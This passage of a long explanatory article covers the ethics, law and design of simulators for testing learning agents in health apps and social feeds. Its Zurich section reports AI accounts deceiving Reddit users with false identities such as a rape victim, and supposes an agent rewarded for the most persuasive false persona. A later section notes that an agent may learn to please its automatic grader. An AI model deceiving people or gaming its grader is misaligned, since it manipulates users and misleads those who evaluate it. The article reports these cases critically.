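These percentages cover only 478 posts, because the researchers excluded the 55% of the sample that had since disappeared from the forum. If the AI comments affected which posts their authors deleted, the comparison with human commenters could be badly wrong. The team profiled hundreds of people to personalise comments, but personalisation made no measurable difference.

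Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the AI comments, which the moderators had released. In 43% of them, the account claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or a personal history. In their post, the moderators listed accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The prompt for the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

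The researchers wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, and that one of them had checked every comment for harm. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the team broke the forum's rule against AI comments.

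The team told the moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on April 26, 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the project, calling its risks minimal. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. Sara Gilbert of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, unlike the university, saw harm to the forum itself, whose members could no longer trust that they were arguing with people.

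The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The moderators replied, in a passage that Willison quotes, that it was "not necessary to experiment on non-consenting human subjects". They pointed out that OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum. A copy can't show whether a real author would have changed their mind, but researchers can study that with volunteers. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), participants consented at the start and knew that they might encounter persuasive material.

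As the researchers describe them, the Zurich accounts did not learn from the deltas they earned during the experiment. An agent that learned from deltas would have been rewarded for continuing to use whichever false identity earned the most. A reviewer who read and approved its first hundred comments would not have seen the later ones.

### Objections to testing and to not testing

Platforms change their feeds all the time without asking anyone, but the public objects mostly when it learns that a company compared two versions. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) examined this apparent inconsistency in 16 studies with 5,873 people, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*.

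In one study, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent infections by reminding doctors of the standard safety steps. Those who read that the director had the steps printed on doctors' badges rated the decision's appropriateness 3.93 out of 5 on average, and those who read that the director put up posters rated it 4.35. When the director instead assigned patients at random to badges or posters to see which saved more lives, the average rating was only 2.74. In the four experiments whose comments the researchers coded, 18% of people who rated a randomised test complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% made this complaint when the director simply imposed a policy, although patients had no more say in that decision.

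The ethical case for running a trial first is strong, because a company that gives everyone an untested policy exposes more people to it than a trial would, asks for no more consent and learns less. Meyer (2019) argued in a talk that, for this reason, health systems often have an ethical obligation to experiment.

It is less clear whether people dislike experiments themselves. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, use desserts as an example. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%, but a random choice between them is unacceptable to 60%. Those people object to one of the desserts, not to randomising. An experiment should therefore be compared with the option each person likes least. When Dietvorst and colleagues estimated this for seven of the nine scenarios, the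 experiments scored 3.48 and the least-liked options 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They had to estimate it by pairing ratings from different people, because each participant in the original studies had rated only one option.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) answered with new studies that found what their paper's title describes, *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*. Mazar and colleagues later concluded that the effect was neither general nor robust. But Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) point out in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that Mazar's team reproduced the effect perfectly when they directly repeated the original study. The effect therefore seems real in at least some situations, but how far it extends is unsettled.

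For a developer, the more important part of Meyer's argument is the condition that both options be acceptable on their own. ADAPT's choice between a reminder and silence meets this condition. The Zurich experiment doesn't, since few people would accept a forum full of bots posing as rape survivors even outside a trial. A learning agent meets the condition only if every action it can take is acceptable and every sequence of those actions is too, such as sending the same reminder every day for a year.

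### Adaptive assignment and the cost of delay

Supporters of learning agents also argue that trial participants do better with an agent than in a fixed trial, because the agent shifts people towards whatever is working. Suppose one drug works for 60% of patients and another for 40%, and nobody knows which is which. A trial that splits 200 patients evenly gives 100 of them the worse drug. An adaptive trial might split the first 40 evenly and then give 80% of the other 160 whichever drug is ahead. The better drug will be ahead about nine times in ten, and then only 52 patients get the worse one. Across all such trials, an average of about 62 patients get the worse drug.

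In the remaining tenth of trials, early bad luck puts the worse drug ahead and 148 patients get it. An agent that kept updating would often correct this, but not always in time. The uneven split also makes the result less precise, so a trial with 148 patients on one drug and 52 on the other needs about 30% more patients to match an even split. Even with those extra patients, only about 68 people get the worse drug when the better one is ahead, instead of 100, so in this example the adaptive trial is still better for its participants.

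A more serious problem is that patients change during the trial. With two equally good drugs, for example, a flu wave might cut everyone's chance of recovery from 60% to 40% after the first 40 patients. The agent then gives most of the later patients whichever drug happened to have the higher recovery rate so far. By the end, that drug appears worse, with a recovery rate of about 43% compared with about 48% for the other. Analysts can correct for this by comparing only patients from the same period, provided that the agent kept giving both drugs throughout and recorded the probability of assigning each one.

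An adaptive trial protects the people in it, but if its result doesn't convince doctors, later patients can still be given the worse treatment. This happened with a heart-lung machine for newborns. In a trial reported in 1985, Robert Bartlett's team raised each new baby's chance of getting whichever treatment was succeeding. One baby got standard care and died, and eleven got the machine and lived. A comparison group of one persuaded few sceptics, so other doctors went on running trials. In a British trial reported in 1996, 59% of the babies assigned to standard care died, against 32% of those assigned to the machine.

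Delay can also harm patients. If a dosing agent would save two of every 100 patients in a hospital network that treats 10,000 a year, six months of extra simulator work would lead to 100 avoidable deaths. The Belmont commission counted forgone benefits among the things that researchers must weigh. But this calculation assumes that the agent works. If it is just as likely to kill two in every 100 as to save them, waiting causes no expected loss of life, and most agents that have never treated a patient are closer to that case. In the texting trial by Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, the agent's messages did no better than random ones. The argument against delay gets stronger as evidence builds that the agent works, so it is a better reason to shorten the last steps before wide release than the first ones.

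### The people behind the simulator's data

Developers who use a simulator to protect people have to build it from other people's records. Few of the users whose records went into Pinterest's simulator probably imagined this use. The Declaration of Helsinki calls for consent to the collection and foreseeable reuse of identifiable data, but lets an ethics committee approve a study without it where consent is impossible or impracticable to obtain. That exception fits a hospital using the records of intensive-care patients who have since died better than it fits an app that still messages its users every day and could ask them.

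Consent is also an issue in research on public posts. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a team that reported having ethical approval but retracted its paper after complaints from the community whose posts the team had used. It also cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies examined mentioned anything like an ethics board.

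Removing names doesn't make records anonymous. In a hospital with 50,000 patients, about 50 will have a disease that affects one in 1,000. Knowing a patient's year of birth and which of ten postcodes they live in will rarely leave more than one match. If a simulator uses a neural network trained on these records, it may reproduce such a patient's record almost exactly, and anyone who can query the simulator could then read the rest of that patient's history. Before sharing a simulator, developers should search its output for near-copies of real records. They can also add noise during training so that no one record has much influence, but this reduces accuracy most for small groups.

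A simulator may infer things that people never disclosed, even if it doesn't copy any real person. The Zurich team's profiling model inferred people's ethnicity and politics from their old comments. According to Swissinfo, this part of the project worried Dominika Blonski, Zurich's data protection commissioner. A simulator that predicts how someone will react to political posts has to make much the same inferences, even if its data has no columns for ethnicity or politics.

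People who are missing from the records pose the opposite problem. ADAPT's simulator is based on 28 patients. In a random sample of that size, a group that makes up 3% of all patients has a 43% chance of not appearing at all. The simulator would still return responses for members of that group, but would base them on other people's behaviour. An average score can hide harm to such a group. A policy that raises recovery by 5 points for 90% of patients and lowers it by 20 points for the other 10% still shows an average gain of 2.5 points.

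Excluding vulnerable people from trials to protect them contributes to this gap, because later simulators are built from the trial data. Under the 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, researchers should weigh the harms of exclusion against those of inclusion. For a simulator, this means at least counting each group's records and not relying on its results for groups with hardly any.

### The law in late 2026

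In the United States, the main regulation is the Common Rule, which applies the Belmont principles to research that federal agencies conduct or fund. It requires review by an ethics board and normally informed consent, though a board can waive consent for minimal-risk research that would be impracticable without the waiver. The rule usually doesn't cover a company that experiments on its own users with its own money. A few states go further; Maryland, for example, extends the federal standards to all human research there. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that people in A/B tests on social media are rarely aware of the test and have no protection as research subjects.

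Universities can fall into the same gap when they experiment through a platform. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability to encourage COVID-19 vaccination* reports a test of adverts on Meta's users in six countries. The ethics board at the University of Texas at Austin found the study exempt and did not require consent, because the researchers would see only totals. That protects users' privacy but doesn't change what they are shown. In hospitals, as Meyer and colleagues point out, many trials of the badges-or-posters kind also fall outside the research rules because they count as "quality improvement".

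The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules on consent and ethics review for clinical studies of medical devices, and they apply no matter who pays for the study. Software that chooses insulin doses is a medical device, and a trial of an unapproved version that poses a significant risk needs the FDA's permission before it starts. An app that only encourages people to walk usually isn't treated as a device.

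The European Union's AI Act draws a line that matters directly to anyone building a simulator. It exempts research and testing on an AI system before its release, but the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment. As adopted in 2024, its live-testing provisions covered a list of high-risk uses that includes emergency patient triage. A developer who wants to test such a system on people before release must:

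- get a testing plan approved by the national authority and register the test
- obtain informed consent, and let people withdraw and have their data deleted
- finish within six months, with one possible extension of six more
- make sure that someone can reverse or disregard the system's outputs

The last condition suits a triage ranking that a nurse can overrule, but would be hard to meet for an agent whose messages people have already read. Medical devices mostly have their own EU rules on clinical studies, which also require consent.

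The EU's Digital Omnibus amendment, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The live-testing provisions are in a separate chapter of the Act, so the delay may not cover them.

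An ordinary social media feed isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, so these consent rules don't apply to it. The Act does ban systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Neither law requires a platform to get users' consent before an A/B test.

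Regulators normally approve a fixed product, but a learning agent can change after approval. The FDA addresses this with predetermined change control plans, and it issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make, how it will retrain and test the software, what results each new version must achieve, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Any change outside the plan may need a new application.

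The FDA's guidance allows for automatic updates, so in principle it could cover an agent that learns in use. But before the agent has learned anything, the manufacturer would have to submit a plan that specifies the limits of how it might change, and show that every version within them is safe. A simulator is an obvious tool for this, and the FDA already accepts a diabetes simulator in place of animal tests for some insulin systems. However, the plan covers only devices that the FDA has authorised. To get a new dosing agent authorised, the manufacturer will usually still need a trial with patients who have agreed to take part.

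## Building a patient simulator

The diabetes simulator that the FDA accepts in place of animal tests runs on equations for how the body handles sugar and insulin. Nobody has equations like that for why people skip brushing their teeth, so developers of other health agents build their simulated patients differently. They have four main options:

| Basis of the simulator | What developers need | What they can test with it | Where it tends to fail |
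|---|---|---|---|
| Equations of physiology | Well-understood biology and laboratory measurements | Drug doses | Biology that the equations leave out |
| A language model that plays the patient | Written cases and a capable model | Conversations | Treatment, because the patient has no body that responds to it |
| A neural network trained on hospital records | Many thousands of records | The choice of medical tests | Actions that doctors rarely took, or took for reasons they didn't record |
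| Statistical models fitted to an earlier trial | A few dozen participants | The timing of app messages | Actions that the earlier trial never tried |

### Equations of physiology

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin leaves their blood sugar high, which gradually damages the body, and too much can put them in a coma. An artificial pancreas automates the dosing. Its sensor measures glucose every few minutes, a program called the controller chooses a dose, and a pump delivers it.

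Researchers at the Universities of Virginia and Padova built the UVA/Padova simulator to test such controllers. As *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* describes, it has a virtual patient, a virtual sensor and a virtual pump, and developers plug in their own controller. The virtual patient is a set of equations for how fast glucose and insulin move between compartments such as the stomach, the gut and the blood. The sensor and the pump make realistic errors. Simulating a day of treatment for one patient takes under two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, so simulating a month for 300 patients takes about five hours.

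The simulator has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The same equations model every patient, but with different values for traits such as how strongly insulin lowers blood sugar. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* explains that the researchers drew these values from statistical distributions describing people with type 1 diabetes, so no virtual patient is a copy of a particular person.

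In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of artificial-pancreas controllers. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* reports that the acceptance also covers some new types of insulin and some glucose sensors. The simulator is not accepted as a substitute for human trials. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good performance in the simulator doesn't guarantee good performance in people, and says that simulation mainly helps to test extreme situations and rule out poor designs.

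Researchers disagree about whether a patient simulator makes animal tests unnecessary. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* reports that nobody had used animals to design insulin controllers since the FDA decided to accept simulator tests in place of animal tests. But *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* argues that developers still need tests in living bodies, because no simulation can include every disturbance a device will meet.

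The simulator's history supports some caution. The version that the FDA accepted in 2008 underestimated low blood sugar, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. In 2013 its developers changed how simulated insulin acts when glucose is low, and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Both versions treated every hour of the day alike, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that a 2017 version added daily rhythms.

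Errors like these matter most when an agent learns in the simulator. If simulated patients rarely have low blood sugar, the agent will learn to treat large doses as safe.

"Tested in the UVA/Padova simulator" can also refer to different setups. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies for Patients* used a commercial version with 33 virtual patients and no daily rhythms. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* used a free reimplementation with 30 virtual patients and tested its agent on 20 of them. To judge such a result, readers need to know which version the researchers used and how many patients it had.

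Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in a customised version of the simulator to recommend insulin doses at mealtimes. The agent adjusts the formula that standard dose calculators use:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ sensitivity − insulin still active

As an invented example, suppose someone eats 60 g of carbohydrate and needs one unit of insulin per 10 g. Their glucose is 60 points above target, each unit lowers it by 30 points, and one unit from an earlier dose is still active. The formula gives 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units. The agent can multiply each of the three terms by anything from 0.2 to 2, so while exploring it could recommend as much as 12 + 4 − 0.2 = 15.8 units. In the simulator, a dose that could kill a real patient only results in a bad score.

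The agent first explored on the simulator's average patient. Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy for each of 10 adults and 10 adolescents, with a safety rule that stopped the agent from lowering the dose when glucose was high or raising it when glucose was low. Compared with the standard calculator, the agent increased time in the target range from 74.1% to 80.9% for adults and from 54.9% to 61.6% for adolescents. Both gains are about 1.6 hours a day. But the same equations simulated the patients in training and testing, so the test couldn't reveal errors in those equations.

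### Language models playing patients

An agent that interviews patients needs a simulated patient that can hold a conversation. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, August 2026) trained an agent to carry out whole online consultations, from the first question to the treatment plan. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash played the patients, and the agent started as the same model.

The researchers first generated about 57,000 written cases covering 81 conditions. For each case, software drew the patient's age, home city and personality from statistics on the US population. Another Gemini model then wrote a matching medical history. In a separate step, the same model checked the cases and corrected or rejected flawed ones.

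Some cases include instructions for the simulated patient to withhold information. In one, a 33-year-old woman called Wendi has swollen lips and says she takes "a blood pressure pill", but she names it only if the doctor asks exactly which one it is. The pill is lisinopril, which she started two weeks ago and which can cause this kind of swelling. A doctor who doesn't ask might well blame an allergy.

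Other rules stop the patient from being too helpful. It answers only the first question when the agent asks several at once, and it keeps its replies under about 50 words. In 2,583 "adversarial" cases, the patient may also, for example, play down symptoms or refuse to go to hospital. At the hardest level, it keeps up a deception over several turns.

After each consultation, a Gemini model compared the conversation and the agent's paperwork with the written case. The reward ran from −3 to 3, gave most weight to the diagnosis and the treatment plan, and included penalties for dangerous mistakes. Liévin and colleagues then tested the agent on 200 new adversarial cases:

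| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good list of possible diagnoses that includes the right one | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a red flag | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Recommended something that could harm this patient | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Underestimated the urgency | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Missed red flags, which are signs of a dangerous condition, fell by 31%, but the trained agent still missed a red flag in almost a third of these cases. The drop in harmful recommendations could be due to chance, and the agent got no better at judging urgency. On ordinary cases, diagnostic accuracy rose only from 86.4% to 88.4%.

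The same automatic grader produced both these scores and the training reward, so part of the improvement may come from the agent learning what the grader scores highly. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their tests outside the simulator as the main evidence. In one, clinicians compared consultations without knowing which agent had produced them, and preferred the trained agent in 87.6% of 97 cases. In another, with 120 simulated patients over three visits each, the agent's score for management reasoning rose from 80.1% to 88.4%, but its combined score for diagnosis and management hardly changed.

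The agent didn't interact with a real patient in any of these tests, and Liévin and colleagues say that prospective validation in real clinics is still necessary. Gemini models wrote, played and graded the training cases, so training wouldn't correct any error they share about how patients behave. The simulator also leaves out the effects of treatment. If the agent recommends the wrong drug, it loses points, but the simulated patient doesn't get worse. An agent can therefore learn to interview patients in the simulator, but not to adjust treatment as a patient's condition changes.

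A rising average score can also hide failures in emergencies. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) used much simpler patients that follow fixed rules, which allowed them to calculate the best possible sequence of questions. When they rewarded a small medical language model for its final decision and subtracted a penalty for each question, it often learned to ask very few questions. This worked for common cases but failed on some rare, dangerous ones. In one case of abdominal pain, the ideal strategy gathered four findings before choosing emergency treatment, but the trained agent decided after one.

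Giving agents extra reward for informative questions helped, and ResidencyRL's reward also gives some credit for taking a thorough history. But Murphy and Saenz's diagnostic test set had only two high-risk cases, too few to measure how well an agent handles emergencies. Developers who simulate patients should generate many emergencies and report the results for them separately.

### Networks trained on hospital records

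A simulator can stay closer to real patients if developers train it on patients' records. *Evolving Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) describes DiagGym, a neural network that simulates a hospital patient while an agent works towards a diagnosis. The agent orders a test, the network generates a plausible result from the patient's record so far, and the agent orders another test or commits to a diagnosis. An agent that learned only from complete records would get no practice in choosing which test to order next. Liévin and colleagues list DiagGym's data source as 118,000 cases from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records.

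The weakness of this approach is that records contain only the tests that doctors chose to order. Suppose 10,000 people arrive with chest pain. Doctors test the 1,000 who look most unwell, and 200 of them have a heart problem. Among the other 9,000, only 90 have one. If nobody recorded who looked unwell, the network cannot distinguish the two groups. It would return a positive result for 20% of the untested patients, or 1,800 people instead of 90.

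This is an example of confounding, a bias that arises when an unrecorded factor influences both the action and the outcome. More records of the same kind wouldn't remove it. It also affects agents that learn from records without a simulator, such as the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis.

### Oralytics: a simulator from 32 people

Most teams that build health apps have no equations and far fewer than 100,000 records. They often have only one small earlier study, as was the case for the team behind Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease. Twice a day, an hour before the user usually brushes, the app's agent decides whether to send an encouraging message. Sensors in an electric toothbrush then record how the user brushes.

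*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator built before the trial. The data came from an earlier study that tracked 32 people's brushing for 28 days. At two sessions a day, that made 1,792 sessions, and people skipped about 40% of them. The earlier study hadn't sent any messages, so its data contained no information about how messages affect brushing, which the agent was supposed to learn.

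The team therefore started with a base simulator of brushing without messages. For each session, it randomly generates whether the person brushes and, if so, for how long. The odds depend on things like the time of day and the previous day's brushing. A single model for all 32 people produced users who were too alike and too regular. Separate models for each person worked better, but the first type the team tried, based on the Poisson distribution, couldn't reproduce people whose brushing times varied a lot. The team then fitted three types of model to each person and kept the one with the smallest error. They checked the result by comparing the simulated and real data on the share of skipped sessions and on the average and spread of brushing times.

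Experts on the team then had to decide how large an effect a message would have. They assumed that a message would matter no more than ordinary influences on brushing, such as the time of day. So they measured how strongly those influences affected the 32 people and used the average as the effect of a message, both on whether someone brushes and on how long. This is a reasonable guess at the size, but it assumes that messages work on average. The team could also have included a version of the simulator in which messages have no effect.

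Trella and colleagues built four variants of the simulator to avoid relying on one guess. In two, a message has the same effect on everyone, and in the other two its effect differs from person to person. Each pair has one version in which behaviour is stable and one in which it drifts with the number of days in the study, because people may, for example, get tired of the messages.

The team compared agents on average brushing time and on how quickly that average rose during the trial. To see how the worst-off quarter of users fared, they also looked at the 25th percentile of users' average brushing times, the value that a quarter of users fall below. An agent that helps only keen brushers raises the average but not the 25th percentile. However, in a trial of 72 people, about 18 rank below that point, and their brushing could get worse without changing it.

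The team tested six contextual bandit agents, which combined two ways of predicting brushing time with three ways of sharing data. One prediction method was a simple linear model, and the other was a more complex model designed for data with many skipped sessions. Each user had a separate agent, four users shared one, or all 72 shared one. Each agent went through 100 simulated trials in each variant.

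The linear agent that pooled everyone's data scored highest in all four variants, both on average and for the worst-off quarter. In the stable variant where messages affect people differently, pooling raised the linear agent's average from 97.2 to 101.3 seconds and the worst-off quarter's figure from 65.6 to 69.8. Trella and colleagues had expected the complex method to do better because it matched the data more closely. They think it had too many quantities to estimate from so little data, since each user supplies only 140 decisions.

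The evidence for pooling the linear agent's data was much stronger than the evidence for choosing the linear method. The pooled linear agent beat the pooled complex one by only about half a second, which is less than the random error in the simulations. The linear method was also easier to compute and less likely to break down during a trial, which were better reasons to choose it.

Trella and colleagues also found that when they used the 32 people's data both to build the simulated users and to give the agents good starting estimates, the agents did well without having to learn much. Such a test mostly shows that the starting estimates match simulated users built from the same data.

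### Oralytics in live use

In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) report a pilot with 10 people in spring 2023. The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, who each took part for 70 days. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that the final agent pooled everyone's data and updated its policy every Sunday. Its reward was now a measure of brushing quality, minus a penalty for messages likely to make later ones less effective.

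A software fault saved the data of 7 of the 79 participants incorrectly, which made them useless for analysis. The agent's service also went down twice, for two days each time. The first outage affected 23 people and the second 24, which together makes 94 person-days, or about 1.7% of the trial. The team had prepared three fallback methods, and the trial used all of them:

| Problem | Fallback | People affected |
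|---|---|---|
| The phone receives no new schedule of messages | The phone uses the last schedule it received | 23 and 24, in the two outages |
| The agent's service can't build a personalised schedule | The service gives each message a 50% chance | 1, 1 and 5, on three occasions |
| Data are missing or malformed | The service stores them, but the agent doesn't learn from them | 1 person for six days, another for two |

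The first fallback worked because every morning the service drew up a new schedule covering the next 70 days, instead of only that day. The first day's decisions used current data. Decisions for the next two weeks used the latest brushing data and assumed that the person hadn't opened the app, because opening it would have fetched a newer schedule. Beyond two weeks, every decision was a coin flip. As a result, participants still got messages based on fairly recent data during a two-day outage.

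Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) trace the causes in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*. For example, as more people joined the trial, the agent's requests for data exceeded a limit, and the data server stopped responding to them. At the time of writing, the team still didn't know why the agent had lost its database connection three times.

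The fallbacks didn't catch every fault. Once, the agent's service was working, but the server that passed schedules to the phones didn't wait long enough for all the schedules and sent some people blank ones. Staff noticed on their monitoring screen that few participants had messages scheduled, and engineers fixed the fault the next business day.

The simulator had prepared the team for noisy data and for differences between users. The team had also expected people to go days without opening the app, which was one reason it chose weekly updates and used them in the simulations. But the simulator couldn't predict any of the software faults, because it modelled users' brushing and didn't include the servers. The team had planned the fallbacks separately, by considering what could break. If it had connected the simulated users to the real software, with four more joining each week, it would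 probably have hit the request limit before the trial.

A 122-person trial of MiWaves, an app to help young adults cut down on cannabis, also had two problems that a behavioural simulator would not have caught. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants without telling the agent, and some of the remaining participants then got decisions meant for someone else. Later, the server ran short of memory twice, and the agent crashed.

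### Rerunning the trial

After the trial, Trella and colleagues built a new simulator from the 72 participants with usable data, which now included their responses to messages. They reran the trial in the simulator 500 times with pooled learning and 500 times with a separate agent for each person. The average brushing score was 69.72 seconds with pooling and 69.38 without. For the worst-off quarter, the scores were 43.05 and 43.02, a difference well within random error.

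So pooling was the right choice, but it gained only a third of a second per session. The first simulator had predicted a gain of four to six seconds for the linear agent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the outcome had changed from brushing time to brushing quality, and the final agent had starting estimates that the early candidates lacked. Still, the first simulator seems to have correctly predicted that pooling would help, but greatly overestimated how much.

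The team also checked whether the agent had learned anything about when to send messages. For each state, it tracked

predicted advantage = estimated benefit of sending a message ÷ uncertainty of that estimate

If this number climbs from week to week, the agent appears to have learned that messages help in that state. But the number can also climb by luck, since the agent chooses its actions partly at random. To see how far luck alone could move the number, the team reran the trial 500 times for each of 16 states, using a simulator where messages had no effect in that state.

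The reruns supported some of what the agent had learned. It had learned to send evening messages to people who had brushed poorly, received few messages and not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that morning messages didn't help people who were already brushing almost ideally, had received several messages and had opened the app. It also appeared to have learned that morning messages helped poor brushers who had received several messages and hadn't opened the app, but the same pattern appeared by chance in the reruns. Testing 16 states also makes it more likely that at least one will show a convincing pattern by chance, so even the clearer results need confirmation.

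None of this shows that Oralytics improves brushing, because the trial had no comparison group without the app. The planned primary analysis compares brushing after a message with brushing when no message was sent. The 2024 trial report leaves that analysis to later work and describes a second phase, a randomised controlled trial planned to start in spring 2025.

### ADAPT: a simulator from 28 people

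The ADAPT simulator for cardiac patients (Liu et al., 2026) is a good example of current practice. An earlier trial had sent activity suggestions at random, so the team could estimate their effects from its data instead of asking experts to guess. The team also built one version with weaker effects and one with stronger, in case the estimates were wrong.

The team modeled 28 of the 43 people who completed the earlier trial. It left out eight who had supplied too little data and seven who already felt so good about exercise that the agent could hardly help them. Both exclusions are understandable, but excluding people with too little data probably makes the simulated patients more diligent about wearing trackers and answering surveys than real ones will be. Each simulated trial draws 75 patients from these 28 models, so it contains at most 28 different kinds of patient.

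To check the simulator, Liu and colleagues ran each person's model 100 times and found the range that held 95% of the simulated values at each point. The real measurements fell inside that range 92.7% of the time for the weekly questionnaire score, 89.9% for step counts, 93.8% for how people expected to feel about being active, and 97.7% for signs of whether they still used the app and tracker.

Those figures are close to the ideal of 95%, but the team had fitted the models to the same measurements, which makes the test easier to pass. The earlier trial also covered only 12 weeks, so the simulator is extrapolating for the last 24 weeks of each simulated trial.

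Liu and colleagues did avoid the problem that the Oralytics team had found. Whenever they built a simulated patient from one participant's data, they set the agent's starting estimates using only the other participants' data. In the live system, if a weekly update fails its checks, the agent will keep using the last version that passed.

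## Building a simulator of social media users

The ADAPT team had data from 28 people to build its simulator with. A social media company has records of millions of users, but its own recommender chose nearly everything they saw, so the records show how they react to one particular feed. Most of the difficulty in building the simulator is predicting how they would react to a different feed.

Developers first choose the logs, then model which posts users see, how users respond, and how their tastes and friendships change. They then define the reward and add the agent they want to test.

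### Choosing the logs

A good log lists every post the system showed, its position in the feed, and what the user did with it, if anything. But Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mirroring Users* that most public datasets for recommender research list only the items people interacted with. In such data, someone who clicked on ten posts out of twenty looks the same as someone who clicked on ten out of a thousand.

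Developers also have to decide whose sessions to include. If 100 people open an app 50 times a day and 900 people open it once, about 85% of a random sample of sessions would come from the 100 heavy users, and the simulator would mostly imitate them. To represent typical users, developers should sample people first and then take sessions from each.

### Which posts users saw

Suppose an app has 1,000 users. The old recommender shows a comedy clip to all of them, and 200 click on it. It shows a woodworking clip only to the 100 users it expects to like woodworking, and 40 of them click. The click rate in the logs is therefore 20% for comedy and 40% for woodworking.

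A simulator that applies these rates to everyone predicts 400 clicks if the agent shows the woodworking clip to all 1,000 users. But if only 5% of the other 900 people would click on it, the true total is 85, with 40 clicks from the first 100 people and 45 from the rest. An agent trained in this simulator would replace the better clip with the woodworking one.

This problem is called exposure bias. The logs contain responses only to what the old system chose to show, much as doctors in the chest-pain example tested only the patients who looked most unwell. Developers can reduce the bias by giving the simulator the same information that the old recommender used to pick the 100 people. The simulator can then tell those people apart from the rest, but it still has no data on how the rest would respond. To collect that data, the app has to show the clip to some of them. If it showed the clip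 to 200 of the 900, chosen at random, about ten would click, which is enough to rule out a click rate close to 40%.

A post's position causes a similar problem. People click more on posts near the top of a feed, partly because of where they appear. If the old system always put football first, researchers can't tell from its logs whether users like football or tend to click on the first post.

When a dataset doesn't record what people were shown, developers have to guess. For each recorded choice, Wei and colleagues built a list by adding 2 to 12 other items. These were random items, items similar users had liked, or items similar to the person's past choices. The simulated user then has options to choose between, but the real person may never have seen the items they supposedly rejected.

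### How users respond

A common response model gives each post a score *u* for how much it appeals to this user. The chance that the user clicks on post *i* is then

P(click on *i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ) ÷ (1 + the sum of exp(*u*) over all the posts shown)

The 1 in the denominator represents the option of clicking on nothing. If a feed shows two posts with scores of 0 and −1, the user clicks on the first 42% of the time, the second 16% of the time, and neither 42% of the time.

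The option to ignore everything is important. Wei and colleagues leave it out, so their simulated users always pick something. Without it, the user in this example would click on the first post 73% of the time and the second 27%, however dull both were. That is acceptable for testing which of two items someone prefers, but useless for testing whether a feed bores people. For the same reason, the model should include some probability that the user closes the app.

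### How tastes and the network change

If the agent is supposed to plan ahead, the posts it shows have to change the simulated user's later interests. A simple rule is to move the user's interests a small fraction of the way towards the topic of each post they watch. With a fraction of 0.01, watching 50 football videos in a day moves the user about 40% of the way towards caring only about football, compared with 5% for a fraction of 0.001.

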